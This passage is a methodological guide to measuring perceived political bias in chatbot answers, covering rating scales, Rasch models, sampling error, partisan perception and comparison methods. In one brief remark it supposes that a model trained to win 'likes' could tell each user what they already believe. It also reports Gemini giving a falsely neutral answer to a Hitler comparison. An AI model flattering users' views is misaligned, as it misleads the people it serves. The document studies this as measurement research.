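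Averages are good enough for most comparisons of two models if one model leads or ties at every point on the scale, or if the ratings have similar spreads and don't pile up at either end. The difference should also be several times its standard error. Ratings of bias often pile up at the low end, because many chatbot answers seem balanced and get a 1 or a 2.

### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression uses the order of the points and estimates the distances between them from the data. In its most common form, the cumulative model, each reader's perception falls on a continuous scale that thresholds divide into ten regions, one for each point.

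Suppose 50% of a model's ratings are above 3 and 16% are above 6. If perceptions follow a normal distribution, the boundary between 3 and 4 lies at the model's average perceived bias, and the boundary between 6 and 7 lies one standard deviation higher. After an update, 16% of ratings are above 3 and 2% are above 6. Both changes fit a drop of one standard deviation in perceived bias. The calculation uses only the order of the ratings, not their numerical values.

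If the share above 3 had fallen while the share above 6 stayed the same, a lower average alone wouldn't explain the change. The update might have improved the mildly slanted answers but not the worst ones, which would increase the spread. Many programs assume equal spreads by default. For models like P and Q, that assumption would bring back some of the error the method is supposed to remove, so the researcher should estimate a separate spread for each model.

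*Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) is a tutorial with code for the free program R. Besides the cumulative model, it covers sequential models, in which a rater in effect moves up the scale one point at a time, and adjacent-category models, which compare each point with its neighbor.

The main drawback of ordinal regression is that its results are harder to explain. "Perceived bias fell by 0.4 standard deviations" means less to most people than "the average rating fell from 4.1 to 3.3". A researcher can make the result easier to understand by converting it into the predicted share of ratings at each point on the scale.

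### Separating the response from the rater

An answer about the minimum wage may average 8 because it seems very biased or because its raters give high scores to everything. The many-facet Rasch model, a type of adjacent-category model, estimates both at once. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, used it to measure hate speech. For a bias rating, the equation is:

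log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that the rater chooses point *k*, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the point below it. The logarithm of their ratio is the log-odds.
- θ is the response's level of perceived bias.
- δ is the item's difficulty, or how biased a response must be to get high ratings on this question. "How insulting is this response to people who disagree?" is probably more difficult than "How one-sided is this response?" With only one question, δ can be 0.
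- α is the rater's severity. A positive number means that the rater needs to see more bias than others do before giving a high rating, so this rater's bias ratings are low. The sign makes sense for exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks.
- τₖ is the threshold for choosing point *k* over the point below.

Suppose a response has a level of 1 and the threshold for choosing 7 over 6 is 0.5. For a rater of average severity (0), the log-odds are 1 − 0 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The odds are e^0.5 = 1.65, so when this rater chooses 6 or 7, the choice is 7 about 62% of the time. That share rises to 82% for a rater with a severity of −1, who tends to give high ratings, and falls to 38% for a rater with a severity of 1.

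To see how the model separates responses from raters, suppose the thresholds are evenly spaced, from −4 for choosing 2 over 1 up to 4 for choosing 10 over 9. Away from the ends of the scale, the predicted rating is then about 5.5 + θ − α. Two raters each score one response that the other doesn't see, and they both score a third:

| Response | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 7 | 4 |
| Seen only by A | 8 | |
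| Seen only by B | | 6 |

1. A rated the shared response 3 points higher than B did, so their severities differ by 3. If the average severity is 0, A's is −1.5 and B's is 1.5.
2. For the response that only A saw, 8 = 5.5 + θ + 1.5, so θ = 1.
3. For the response that only B saw, 6 = 5.5 + θ − 1.5, so θ = 2.

The response with the lower rating seems more biased once the model takes severity into account.

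Estimating how much two raters differ in severity takes more than one response. With these thresholds, a rater's scores for the same response vary by about one point, so the estimated difference has a standard error of about 1.4 if both rate one response and 0.6 if both rate six.

If A and B had rated no responses in common, the model couldn't separate severity from bias. A's rating of 8 would fit a level of 1 with a severity of −1.5 and a level of 2.5 with a severity of 0 equally well. Raters can also be linked indirectly, for example if A and B each share responses with C. Every group of raters needs to be linked to the rest, and reference responses are a simple way to ensure this.

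Subtracting each rater's own average is a simpler correction, but it works only if all raters score a similar mix of responses. If A got the most slanted responses, the subtraction would remove real bias along with A's severity. Subtraction also treats a one-point difference the same everywhere on the scale, even though differences shrink near the top. In the example above, raising a response's level from 4 to 5 increases an average rater's predicted rating only from 9.2 to 9.7.

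The Rasch model gives each rater a single severity, so it can't describe someone who gives high scores only to answers that oppose a higher minimum wage, unless the researcher adds a term for that. A severity of 0 means "average for these raters", so if most of them support a higher minimum wage, the adjusted scores still reflect mainly what supporters perceive.

### Points that raters skip

Thresholds that don't rise along the scale are a sign that raters aren't using the points as the researcher intended.

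Suppose raters of average severity score one response, and 30 choose 5, 10 choose 6 and 40 choose 7. The log-odds of 6 over 5 are log(10/30) = −1.10, and the log-odds of 7 over 6 are log(40/10) = 1.39. If the response's level is 0, the threshold for 6 is 1.10 and the threshold for 7 is −1.39. These thresholds are disordered, since choosing 7 over 6 takes less perceived bias than choosing 6 over 5. Raters who see too much bias for a 5 tend to choose 7 rather than 6.

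Disordered thresholds can occur even when people understand the order of the points. If other people's ratings place the responses that get a 6 between those that get a 5 and those that get a 7, raters understand the order but rarely use the 6, and merging it with a neighboring point loses little information. Otherwise, the label for 6 probably needs rewriting.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

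The largest published example of this method comes from hate speech research. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes ratings by 11,143 crowd workers of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. People wrote all the comments, so the corpus contains no ratings of language model responses, but it is useful here as a test of the method.

Raters answered ten questions about each comment, most of them on five-point scales. The questions ranged from whether the comment's sentiment was negative to whether it called for killing a large group of people. The estimated difficulties followed roughly that order, from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide.

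Each rater scored six comments from a reference set, which ranged from supportive to genocidal, and 20 from the main collection. Each comment in the main collection went to four raters, in overlapping batches. Kennedy and colleagues confirmed that this design linked all the raters in a single network. Reliability was 0.94 for both the comments' scores and the raters' severities.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* estimates that its scale, which has a reliability of 0.94, can distinguish only five or six levels of hatefulness, even with ten questions per comment. A single ten-point question will probably distinguish fewer levels unless many people rate each response.

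The raters couldn't use all the points consistently, so the researchers merged some of them:

| Questions | Points offered | Points kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, respect | 5 | 5 |
| Insult, attacking or defending | 5 | 4 |
| Humiliation | 5 | 3 |
| Inferior or superior status, dehumanization, violence, genocide | 5 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 3 | 2 |

Kennedy and colleagues partly blame the labels, because people interpret "agree" and "strongly agree" differently. Another likely reason is that a comment either calls for killing people or doesn't, which leaves little for the middle points to describe.

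Kennedy and colleagues also argue that raters don't have to agree with one another, as long as each rater is consistent. If one rater is much more severe than another, they should give the same comment different scores, and the model allows for that. Close agreement may be a bad sign if the raters share a prejudice.

To measure consistency, they used a statistic called infit, which compares the randomness in a rater's answers with what the model predicts. The expected value is 1. A high value suggests careless answers, and a very low one suggests the rater kept choosing the same few options. The researchers excluded raters with values below 0.37 or above 1.9, as well as those who failed other checks, such as finishing too quickly. The 2022 paper reports that 24% of raters were excluded, leaving 8,472. The longer 2020 account describes further exclusions that bring the total to 32%.

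In a study of perceived bias, a high infit can also mean that a careful rater ranks the responses differently from most people. A high infit isn't enough reason to exclude someone, and neither is low agreement with other raters.

### Nine language models on the same scale

In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated up to 5,990 of the human-written comments on the original scales, before any merging.

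The thresholds were in order for the questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation, and attacking or defending. Insult and status each had one step out of order. The thresholds for dehumanization, violence, and genocide showed no overall order.

Yet the models mostly agreed with one another. On the question about violence, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, compared with 0.70 for human raters. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that agreement alone can't show that a rating scale works. Nine models can agree closely if they all jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at about the same place, which leaves the points in between with very little meaning.

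The contrast isn't perfect, because the researchers calculated agreement on a separate set of 70 reference comments. The genocide question also had fairly low agreement (0.55) as well as disordered thresholds.

When Sachdeva and Boudol placed the models on the human scale, all nine had lower severities than the median human, which means they called comments hateful more readily. Severity also varied among the models, with GPT-5.4 at −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B at −0.76. The difference of 0.58 means GPT-OSS's odds of choosing a point on the rating scale over the next less hateful one were e^0.58 = 1.8 times those of GPT-5.4.

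A single severity value didn't fully describe how the models rated, however. They applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than they called comments dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. For example, one comment insulted an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, while the models did so in 22% of their ratings.

Despite these differences, the models ranked the comments much as people did. The comments' scores on a scale built only from the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with their scores on the human scale. A researcher who only needs to rank comments could probably accept the disordered thresholds, but one who wants to know what a rating of 4 means could not.

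A ten-point scale for one-sidedness has nine thresholds that could be out of order, so it is an open question whether people or models would use one in a more orderly way.

### How uncertain an average is

Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts about politics, gets one answer to each from a model, and collects 200 ratings of each answer, for a total of 4,000 ratings. Perceived bias varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and ratings of the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 2 points.

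If the 4,000 ratings were independent, their overall standard deviation would be √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and the standard error of the average would be 2.5 / √4,000 = 0.04. But 200 ratings of one answer provide very little information about how the model responds to other prompts. The correct formula treats the two kinds of variation separately:

standard error = √(1.5² / 20 + 2² / 4,000) = √(0.1125 + 0.001) = 0.34

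The margin of error is therefore about ±0.7 points instead of ±0.08. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 20 prompts, so more raters would hardly help:

| Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.04 |

The naive figure of 0.04 is correct only if every rating is of an answer to a different prompt.

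For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of ratings per prompt is (2 / 1.5) × √(cost of a prompt / cost of a rating). If adding a prompt costs nine times as much as one rating, the best number is four. This design is best for estimating the model's overall average, but a researcher who also wants a trustworthy score for each answer needs more ratings per answer.

A comparison of two models is more precise when both answer the same prompts, because a prompt that provokes slanted answers tends to affect both models. Suppose the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts is 0.8, apart from rating noise. With 20 prompts and 200 ratings per answer, the standard error of the difference is 0.22, compared with 0.48 if each model had a separate set of prompts.

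Under the same assumptions, a study needs about 54 shared prompts with ten ratings per answer (1,080 ratings in total) to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. With 200 ratings per answer, it needs only about 30 prompts, but 12,000 ratings in all.

These calculations leave out several things:

- **Raters who score many responses.** Their severity affects all their ratings, so the errors aren't independent. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 1, as part of the rating noise of 2. If the same 200 people rate all 20 answers, the standard error barely changes. But if the same ten people rate 100 answers, it is 0.35, not the 0.16 that the formula gives.
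- **Prompts on the same topic.** Ten questions about the minimum wage provide less information about a model's political bias in general than ten questions about different issues.
- **Randomness in the model.** A model may answer the same prompt differently next time. With one answer per prompt, the researcher can't tell this variation apart from differences between prompts.

The between-prompt term applies only if the researcher wants to generalize to other prompts. If only these 20 prompts matter, the standard error falls to 2 / √4,000 = 0.03, although that figure doesn't account for randomness in the model's answers.

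A statistical model with separate terms for prompts and raters can estimate the standard error from the data. A bootstrap can also do this if it resamples whole prompts and whole raters rather than single ratings.

### What to report

A paper should report how many ratings each model received at each point on the scale. This takes one table row per model and lets readers check whether one model leads at every point or recalculate the scores with different spacing between points. Publishing the individual ratings, with anonymous codes for prompts and raters, is even better.

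The average is still worth reporting because readers understand it. It should come with a standard error and the numbers of prompts, raters and ratings it is based on. For example, a researcher could write, "Model X averaged 4.2 (standard error 0.34, from 20 prompts with 200 ratings each), and 18% of its ratings were 7 or higher." The researcher should choose the cut-off of 7 before seeing the data, to avoid picking the one that makes a model look best or worst.

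An ordinal model is a good check on the average. If both rank the language models the same way, researchers can lead with the average and mention the check in a sentence. If they disagree, the ranking depends on assumptions about the spacing of the scale points or the spread of the ratings, and researchers should say so and show the distributions. Researchers who adjust for rater severity should also publish the unadjusted scores, the number of raters excluded, and the reasons for excluding them.

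## Finding out whose perception the score records

Suppose supporters of a higher minimum wage rate a response 3 out of 10 for bias and opponents rate it 8. The average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.0 in a sample with 60% supporters and 6.0 in a sample with 40% supporters. A company that used the first sample in spring and the second in autumn would conclude that perceived bias had risen by one point, even though neither the response nor either group's rating of it had changed.

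The average also describes very few of the raters. Here are invented ratings from 100 supporters and 100 opponents:

| Rating | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 45 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Opponents | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The groups average about 3 and 8, and all 200 raters together average about 5.5. Only 25 of the 200 chose a 5 or a 6, but anyone who sees just the 5.5 will probably think most raters found the response moderately biased.

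### Averages for each group

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting each group's average and distribution next to the overall figure. The groups should usually be the two sides of the issue, which means asking raters for their own position. Party is a cruder substitute. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a raise, and supporters rate the response 3 while opponents rate it 8, Democrats will average 4.0 and Republicans 6.5. That gap is only half the gap between supporters and opponents. Real opinions are mixed in this way. When Stray and colleagues asked participants for their positions on four issues, a majority gave some liberal and some conservative answers.

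It is best to choose the groups before seeing the ratings. A researcher who tries twenty unrelated ways of splitting the raters, none of which affects the ratings, still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. The groups also need to be large enough. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two groups' average ratings has a margin of error of about ±1 point with 30 raters per group.

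When a sample has too many people from one side, the researcher can weight the ratings:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

If supporters are 60% of the sample but half of the target population, each supporter counts as 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 of a rater and each opponent as 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The weighted average is 5.5 both for this sample and for the one with 40% supporters.

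Weighting makes the average less precise. With 200 raters, 60% of them supporters, the weighted average is about as precise as one from 192 evenly divided raters. With 90% supporters, that number falls to 72, because 20 opponents now carry half the weight. Weighting also can't make those 20 people typical of opponents in general.

The researcher still has to decide which population to weight to. If 65% of the public supports a raise, weighting to the public gives 4.75, an estimate of the average person's perception. Weighting the two sides equally gives 5.5, which is more useful to a company that wants both sides to accept its answers. A stricter company could look only at the higher group average, 8, so that a low average from one side can't offset it.

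### The hostile media effect

The opponents' 8 might mean they noticed a slant that supporters missed. But people on both sides of an issue may also tend to see slant against themselves, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. The name comes from *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), which reports an experiment on television news.

In September 1982, a militia killed civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and American news programs debated how far Israel was responsible. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of this coverage in six segments. Beforehand, 68 of the students had described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. Most watched in small groups that included all three kinds of viewer, then filled in a questionnaire.

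| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = strongly biased against, 9 = strongly biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the same programs favored the other side. On a scale where 5 meant "fair and impartial," equal numbers of the two groups would have averaged 4.8. That average would suggest that the students saw the programs as almost perfectly balanced, but neither group rated them that way.

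A scale from 1 to 10 for the amount of bias would have been misleading in a different way. The two groups' averages were 2.1 and 1.7 points from the middle, so the groups might have given similar scores on it. Without a second question about direction, the researcher would then have reported that the groups agreed.

Vallone and colleagues propose two explanations. People who believe most of the evidence supports their side will find an evenly divided report unfair, even if they describe its content accurately. They may also perceive or remember the content differently. The students' estimates of favorable and unfavorable references support the second explanation, because the same tapes can't have been both mostly favorable and mostly unfavorable to Israel. In a study of chatbots, a researcher could distinguish the two by asking raters how many arguments the response gave for each side.

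The experiment doesn't show that the coverage was balanced. The neutral students thought it leaned somewhat against Israel, and their answers were much closer to those of the pro-Israeli group. They weren't necessarily right, but we can't assume that the truth lay halfway between the partisans either. Choosing well-informed raters wouldn't have settled the question, because partisans on both sides who said they knew more about the crisis saw more bias.

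The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had been fair. Among those who saw favoritism, 89% thought it worked against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Carter and Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. For the Beirut experiment, by contrast, the researchers deliberately recruited some of the students from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli associations.

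Perloff reviewed three decades of research and reports that many experiments and surveys have found the effect in various domains. Later researchers also distinguish a weaker form, in which both sides see a slant in the same direction but the side it hurts sees more of it. Politically divided ratings of chatbots may follow this weaker pattern more often than the pattern in the Beirut study.

### When both parties see the same lean

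In the 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments (about 18 each) of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. One question, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, was whether the minimum wage should be significantly increased or stay at its current level.

Grimmer describes the study's questions in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Raters who compared two responses said which one was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. This lets the researchers separate how often a model's responses seem biased from the direction of the bias.

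Harrison reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. If raters had simply seen bias against their own side, Democrats would have called the answers right-leaning.

The Democrats' ratings are more informative. A Republican who calls a left-leaning answer biased may be reacting to the slant or simply disagreeing with the answer. Disagreement is a harder explanation to support when a Democrat gives the same rating, because the answer probably favors their own side. A particular model's reputation is also an unlikely explanation, since raters didn't know which model had written an answer, though some may have expected chatbots in general to lean left.

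Polarization Research Lab writes that Democrats and Republicans agree that nearly all the models are biased toward Democratic views, but Republicans perceived a more drastic slant. Hall says in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers tested newer models in late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models, and Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats or independents did.

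Perceived slant also varies a lot between topics, which the overall scores don't show. According to Fox Business, OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers lean Democratic. Raters saw it as leaning Democratic on 27 topics and neutral on three. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. Raters saw it as leaning Democratic on six topics, Republican on three and neutral on 21, so its near-zero average wasn't mainly the result of opposite leans canceling out.

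Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't think their raters mistook facts for slant, because most of the questions were about values and people in both parties saw a lean. But they caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria for judging a model's political answers. Their results are good evidence that many Americans, including many Democrats, found these answers left-leaning, but they don't show how an answer would have to change to be accurate, or whether the same people would see a lean in plain statements of fact. Hall told Harrison that the team planned to test questions with clear facts next, and that a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might itself seem biased.

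### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral response as one that people on both sides approve of as much as possible, and about equally. To test the idea, they built PARETO, a dataset of 208,152 ratings from 7,434 Americans.

The study covered 20 issues, including a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour. For each issue, the researchers prepared ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favor of the policy to strongly against it. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer of at most 150 words, which gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended without taking a position. The researchers varied which side came first in the balanced answers.

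Participants stated their own position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then marked how far they agreed with seven statements, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1). Five were about the response:

- The AI did a good job of summarizing this issue.
- I approve of this AI response.
- This AI response is biased against my view.
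- This AI response is fair.
- This AI response includes my view.

The other two were about trusting the AI and being willing to use it for later questions. These are the average approval scores over all 20 issues:

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
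| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's usual answers and the balanced answers each had nearly equal approval from the two sides, but both sides approved of the balanced answers more. Equal approval alone is a poor goal, because a response that everyone dislikes would achieve it. The researchers first eliminate any response that another one beats on one side without doing worse on the other. They call the remaining responses the Pareto frontier and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The balanced response was chosen on 12 of the 20 issues, while Grok's usual response reached the frontier on only one.

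The results for single issues are less certain. Each type of response had about 186 raters per issue, or roughly 93 per side. If approval has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each side, a gap of less than about 0.09 could easily be due to chance. But balanced responses won on far more issues than the runner-up, which won on three, so chance is an unlikely explanation for their overall lead.

Grok's ratings also show why approval can't stand in for perceived slant. In Hall's late-summer ratings, people saw Grok as the most left-slanted of the major models, yet in PARETO the two sides approved of it about equally. The studies used different prompts and probably different versions of Grok, so the results don't contradict each other, but equal approval still isn't evidence that readers saw no slant.

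The PARETO results suggest that the hostile media effect is weak for short, balanced answers. If it were strong, both sides would have tended to agree that these answers were biased against them. Instead, both sides leaned toward disagreeing, with averages above 0.60 after the researchers reversed the scores so that higher meant less perceived bias. The participants were volunteers from Prolific rather than activists, which may explain part of the difference from the Beirut experiment.

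Some people did react the way the students had. Participants gave very low scores to only 4% of the balanced responses, about 150. In 45% of the explanations for those scores, participants complained that the presentation was one-sided, although all of those responses gave both sides the same space. These readers may have thought that their side got weaker arguments, and they could have been right, since equal length doesn't guarantee equal strength. The 45% figure is approximate because the language model that sorted the explanations wasn't given the responses.

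Others objected to hearing from the other side at all. Approval fell by less than 10% on average when an answer was balanced instead of taking the person's side, but it fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to "disapproval of even including the other side". People who disliked the balanced answers complained of false balance in 10% of their explanations, compared with 6% for the models' usual answers.

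A low approval score can come from a rater who thinks the response leaves out their side, or from one who thinks it should have left out the opposing side. The developer would need to make opposite changes to satisfy these two raters.

### Bias or dislike

All seven statements in PARETO correlated positively with one another, mostly moderately to strongly. People who approved of a response also tended to call it fair, trust the AI and deny that the response was biased against them. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure a single underlying construct. They had expected this because ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness were also correlated in research on news credibility.

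The rival explanation is that people who like a response, or agree with it, give it good marks for everything. The statements would then correlate even if approval, fairness and lack of bias were different things. The researchers call the construct "ideologically-motivated approval", which fits this explanation fairly well. If this explanation is right, a bias rating partly measures how much the reader agrees with the response.

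The bias statement had the weakest correlations, but it was also the only reversed one, so this doesn't show that it measures something separate. A tendency to agree with everything could account for the difference. Suppose people's real opinions on two statements have a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 1 each, and that this tendency adds an unrelated variance of 0.25:

- If both statements are positive, the tendency pushes both answers the same way, and the correlation is (0.8 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.84.
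- If one is negative and the researcher reverses its scores, the tendency pushes the answers apart, and the correlation is (0.8 − 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.44.

The researchers also intended the statement as an attention check, but they describe excluding people only for other reasons. Excluding people who both approved of a response and called it biased against them would have artificially raised the correlation.

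Comparing scores for different kinds of answer is more informative than looking at correlations. People would rate balanced answers as fairer than one-sided answers that took their own side if "fair" meant only "balanced", and as less fair if it meant only "I agree". In PARETO, the two kinds of answer got nearly the same fairness scores, as one would expect if balance and agreement both mattered and roughly canceled out. Approval was about 8% lower for the balanced answers, so agreement seems to matter more for approval than for fairness, and the two statements aren't interchangeable even though they correlate.

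A similar experiment could separate one-sidedness from disagreement in ratings from 1 to 10. Each rater would read one of three answers about the minimum wage and say how one-sided it was. The results might look like this:

| Response | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues only for a raise | 5 | 9 |
| Argues only against a raise | 9 | 5 |
| Argues for both sides | 3 | 3 |

In these invented results, raters give one-sided answers they agree with a 5, which is 2 points more than they give the balanced answer. Disagreement can't explain that difference. Disagreeing with a one-sided answer adds another 4 points. A researcher with results like these should conclude that the question detects one-sidedness, but that disagreement affects the scores more. If raters gave one-sided answers they agreed with a 3, the same as the balanced answer, there would be no sign that the question measured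 one-sidedness.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have the same problem more severely. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that a "like" is a useful signal but doesn't show whether the reaction had anything to do with slant. A model trained to get likes could end up telling each user what they already believe.

### What a high score supports

Suppose a response about the minimum wage averages 8 out of 10 for bias. If the raters read it properly and understood the scale, then on average they found it biased in the sense the question specified, since they can't be wrong about how it seemed to them. To extend the claim to Americans in general, researchers need a sample that resembles Americans, or weights that make up for the differences, and separate results for each political side.

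To conclude that a response is one-sided, researchers need evidence about its text. Coders who haven't seen the ratings could list the arguments on each side and judge how fully the response develops them. The ratings can help if supporters and opponents of a raise both say that the response favors it, because supporters have little reason to invent a slant toward their own side. If each side says the response favors the other, the ratings can't show whether the response is one-sided.

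A high score for one response is weak evidence about the model that wrote it. A researcher who wants to know whether the model treats groups of users unequally needs matched prompts, repeated often enough to rule out chance. Testing for a political lean requires many topics and normal conditions of use.

The instructions given to a model can greatly affect how one-sided its answers are. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT presented left-leaning arguments more often than the other models. A LessWrong post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, reports similar results with the newspaper's instructions, which included a 30-word limit. The share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the extra instructions. A 30-word answer has little room for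 a second side, so raters could correctly call it one-sided and still learn little about ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

Whether the developer should change the response is partly a question of values, which ratings can't decide. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with prompts that ask for help with writing. On 20 issues, the models' positions were much closer to Democrats' positions than to Republicans', with average distances of about 0.3 and 0.8. But the paper points out that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it. One developer could accept that Republicans see a lean there and still think the training was right, while another might want the model to present both sides of any issue that divides the public.

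### An accurate statement that one side finds biased

The hardest case is a correct response that one side still scores as highly biased. Suppose a chatbot correctly writes that a state's minimum wage has lost a fifth of its purchasing power in ten years. Supporters of a raise give the response a 2 for bias, and opponents give it an 8.

Someone should first check the figure against wage and price data, not the raters' opinions. The developer should correct it if it is wrong, whatever the ratings are. Even if it is right, the opponents may still have a reasonable complaint, because the response's selection of facts or its wording can favor one side. For example, it might mention lost purchasing power but leave out possible job losses, or say that inflation "robbed" workers.

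The researcher can test these explanations by randomly assigning new opponents to one of four versions, each of which keeps the correct figure:

| Version | Opponents' average |
|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 |
| Neutral wording | 7.6 |
| Adds a sentence about possible job losses | 4.9 |
| Both changes | 4.6 |

In these invented results, the main problem was the omission, which the developer can fix by adding a sentence, without removing anything true. The developer should also check that the sentence is accurate and that supporters don't see the new version as slanted the other way.

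If the opponents' average had stayed near 8 in every version, they would probably have been objecting to the fact itself, or to what they thought it implied. The rating would still accurately record their perception, and it might help the developer decide how to explain the figure or whether to cite its source. It wouldn't be a good reason to remove the figure or pretend it was in doubt.

Stray and colleagues hope that seeking approval from both sides will make models more accurate, since people tend to object to misleading arguments from the other side. They present this as a hypothesis, and their study deliberately avoided purely factual questions. Both sides can also make the same mistake, or prefer a vague answer to an accurate one that neither likes.

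Too much concern for neutrality can produce obvious errors. Hall recalls in *AI's Political Architecture* that someone asked Google's Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each person to decide.

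## Checking the scores against other methods

Suppose a company rewrites its chatbot's answer about the minimum wage, and the average bias rating falls from 5.1 to 4.6. The company can check this result by showing people both answers and asking which is more one-sided. If most people say the new answer is, at least one of the two methods has mismeasured how one-sided the answers seem.

### Paired comparison

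In a paired comparison, a rater reads two responses and chooses the one with more of some quality, such as one-sidedness. Rater severity hardly matters here. One rater might score two responses 2 and 4 for one-sidedness, and another might score them 7 and 9, but both would choose the second response.

Political disagreement still matters, so researchers should report each side's choices separately, as they would with ratings.

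The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into scores. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, use it in this form:

P(i over j) = e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ)

P is the probability that a rater chooses response *i* over response *j*, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the responses' scores. The log-odds of choosing *i* are zᵢ − zⱼ, so P is 50% when the scores are equal.

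Suppose 90 people compare every pair of four responses and choose the more one-sided one:

| Pair | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 30 |
| A and C | 72 | 18 |
| A and D | 80 | 10 |
| B and C | 60 | 30 |
| B and D | 72 | 18 |
| C and D | 60 | 30 |

1. Only differences between scores matter, so set D's score to 0.
2. The odds of choosing C over D are 60/30 = 2, so C's score is log 2 = 0.69.
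3. In the same way, B's score is log(72/18) = 1.39 and A's is log(80/10) = 2.08.
4. These scores should also predict the other pairs. For A and B, the formula gives 8 / (8 + 4) = 67%, which is 60 people out of 90.

Real choices never fit this neatly, so a program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

A large gap between two scores means that people choose consistently, but they may still see only a small difference in bias. Suppose two answers are identical, except that one calls a raise "reckless". Nearly everyone who notices the word will choose that answer as the more biased one, so the gap will be large, even if the same people would rate the answers 3 and 4.

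The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 6 with four responses to 4,950 with a hundred, but people don't have to compare them all. One of the datasets that Licht and colleagues used has 935 campaign ads and 9,489 compared pairs, about 2% of the possible number.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each task. A rater sees four responses and chooses the most and least one-sided. If the rater chooses A as the most one-sided and D as the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C both rank above D. These two choices order five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

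A response's score is the share of times raters chose it as the most one-sided minus the share of times they chose it as the least. Here are invented results from ten raters:

| Response | Chosen as most | Chosen as least | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| D | 0 | 7 | −0.7 |

When there are more than four responses, researchers create many overlapping sets of four, so that each response appears with different combinations of the others. A common design has twice as many sets as responses, which puts each response in eight sets.

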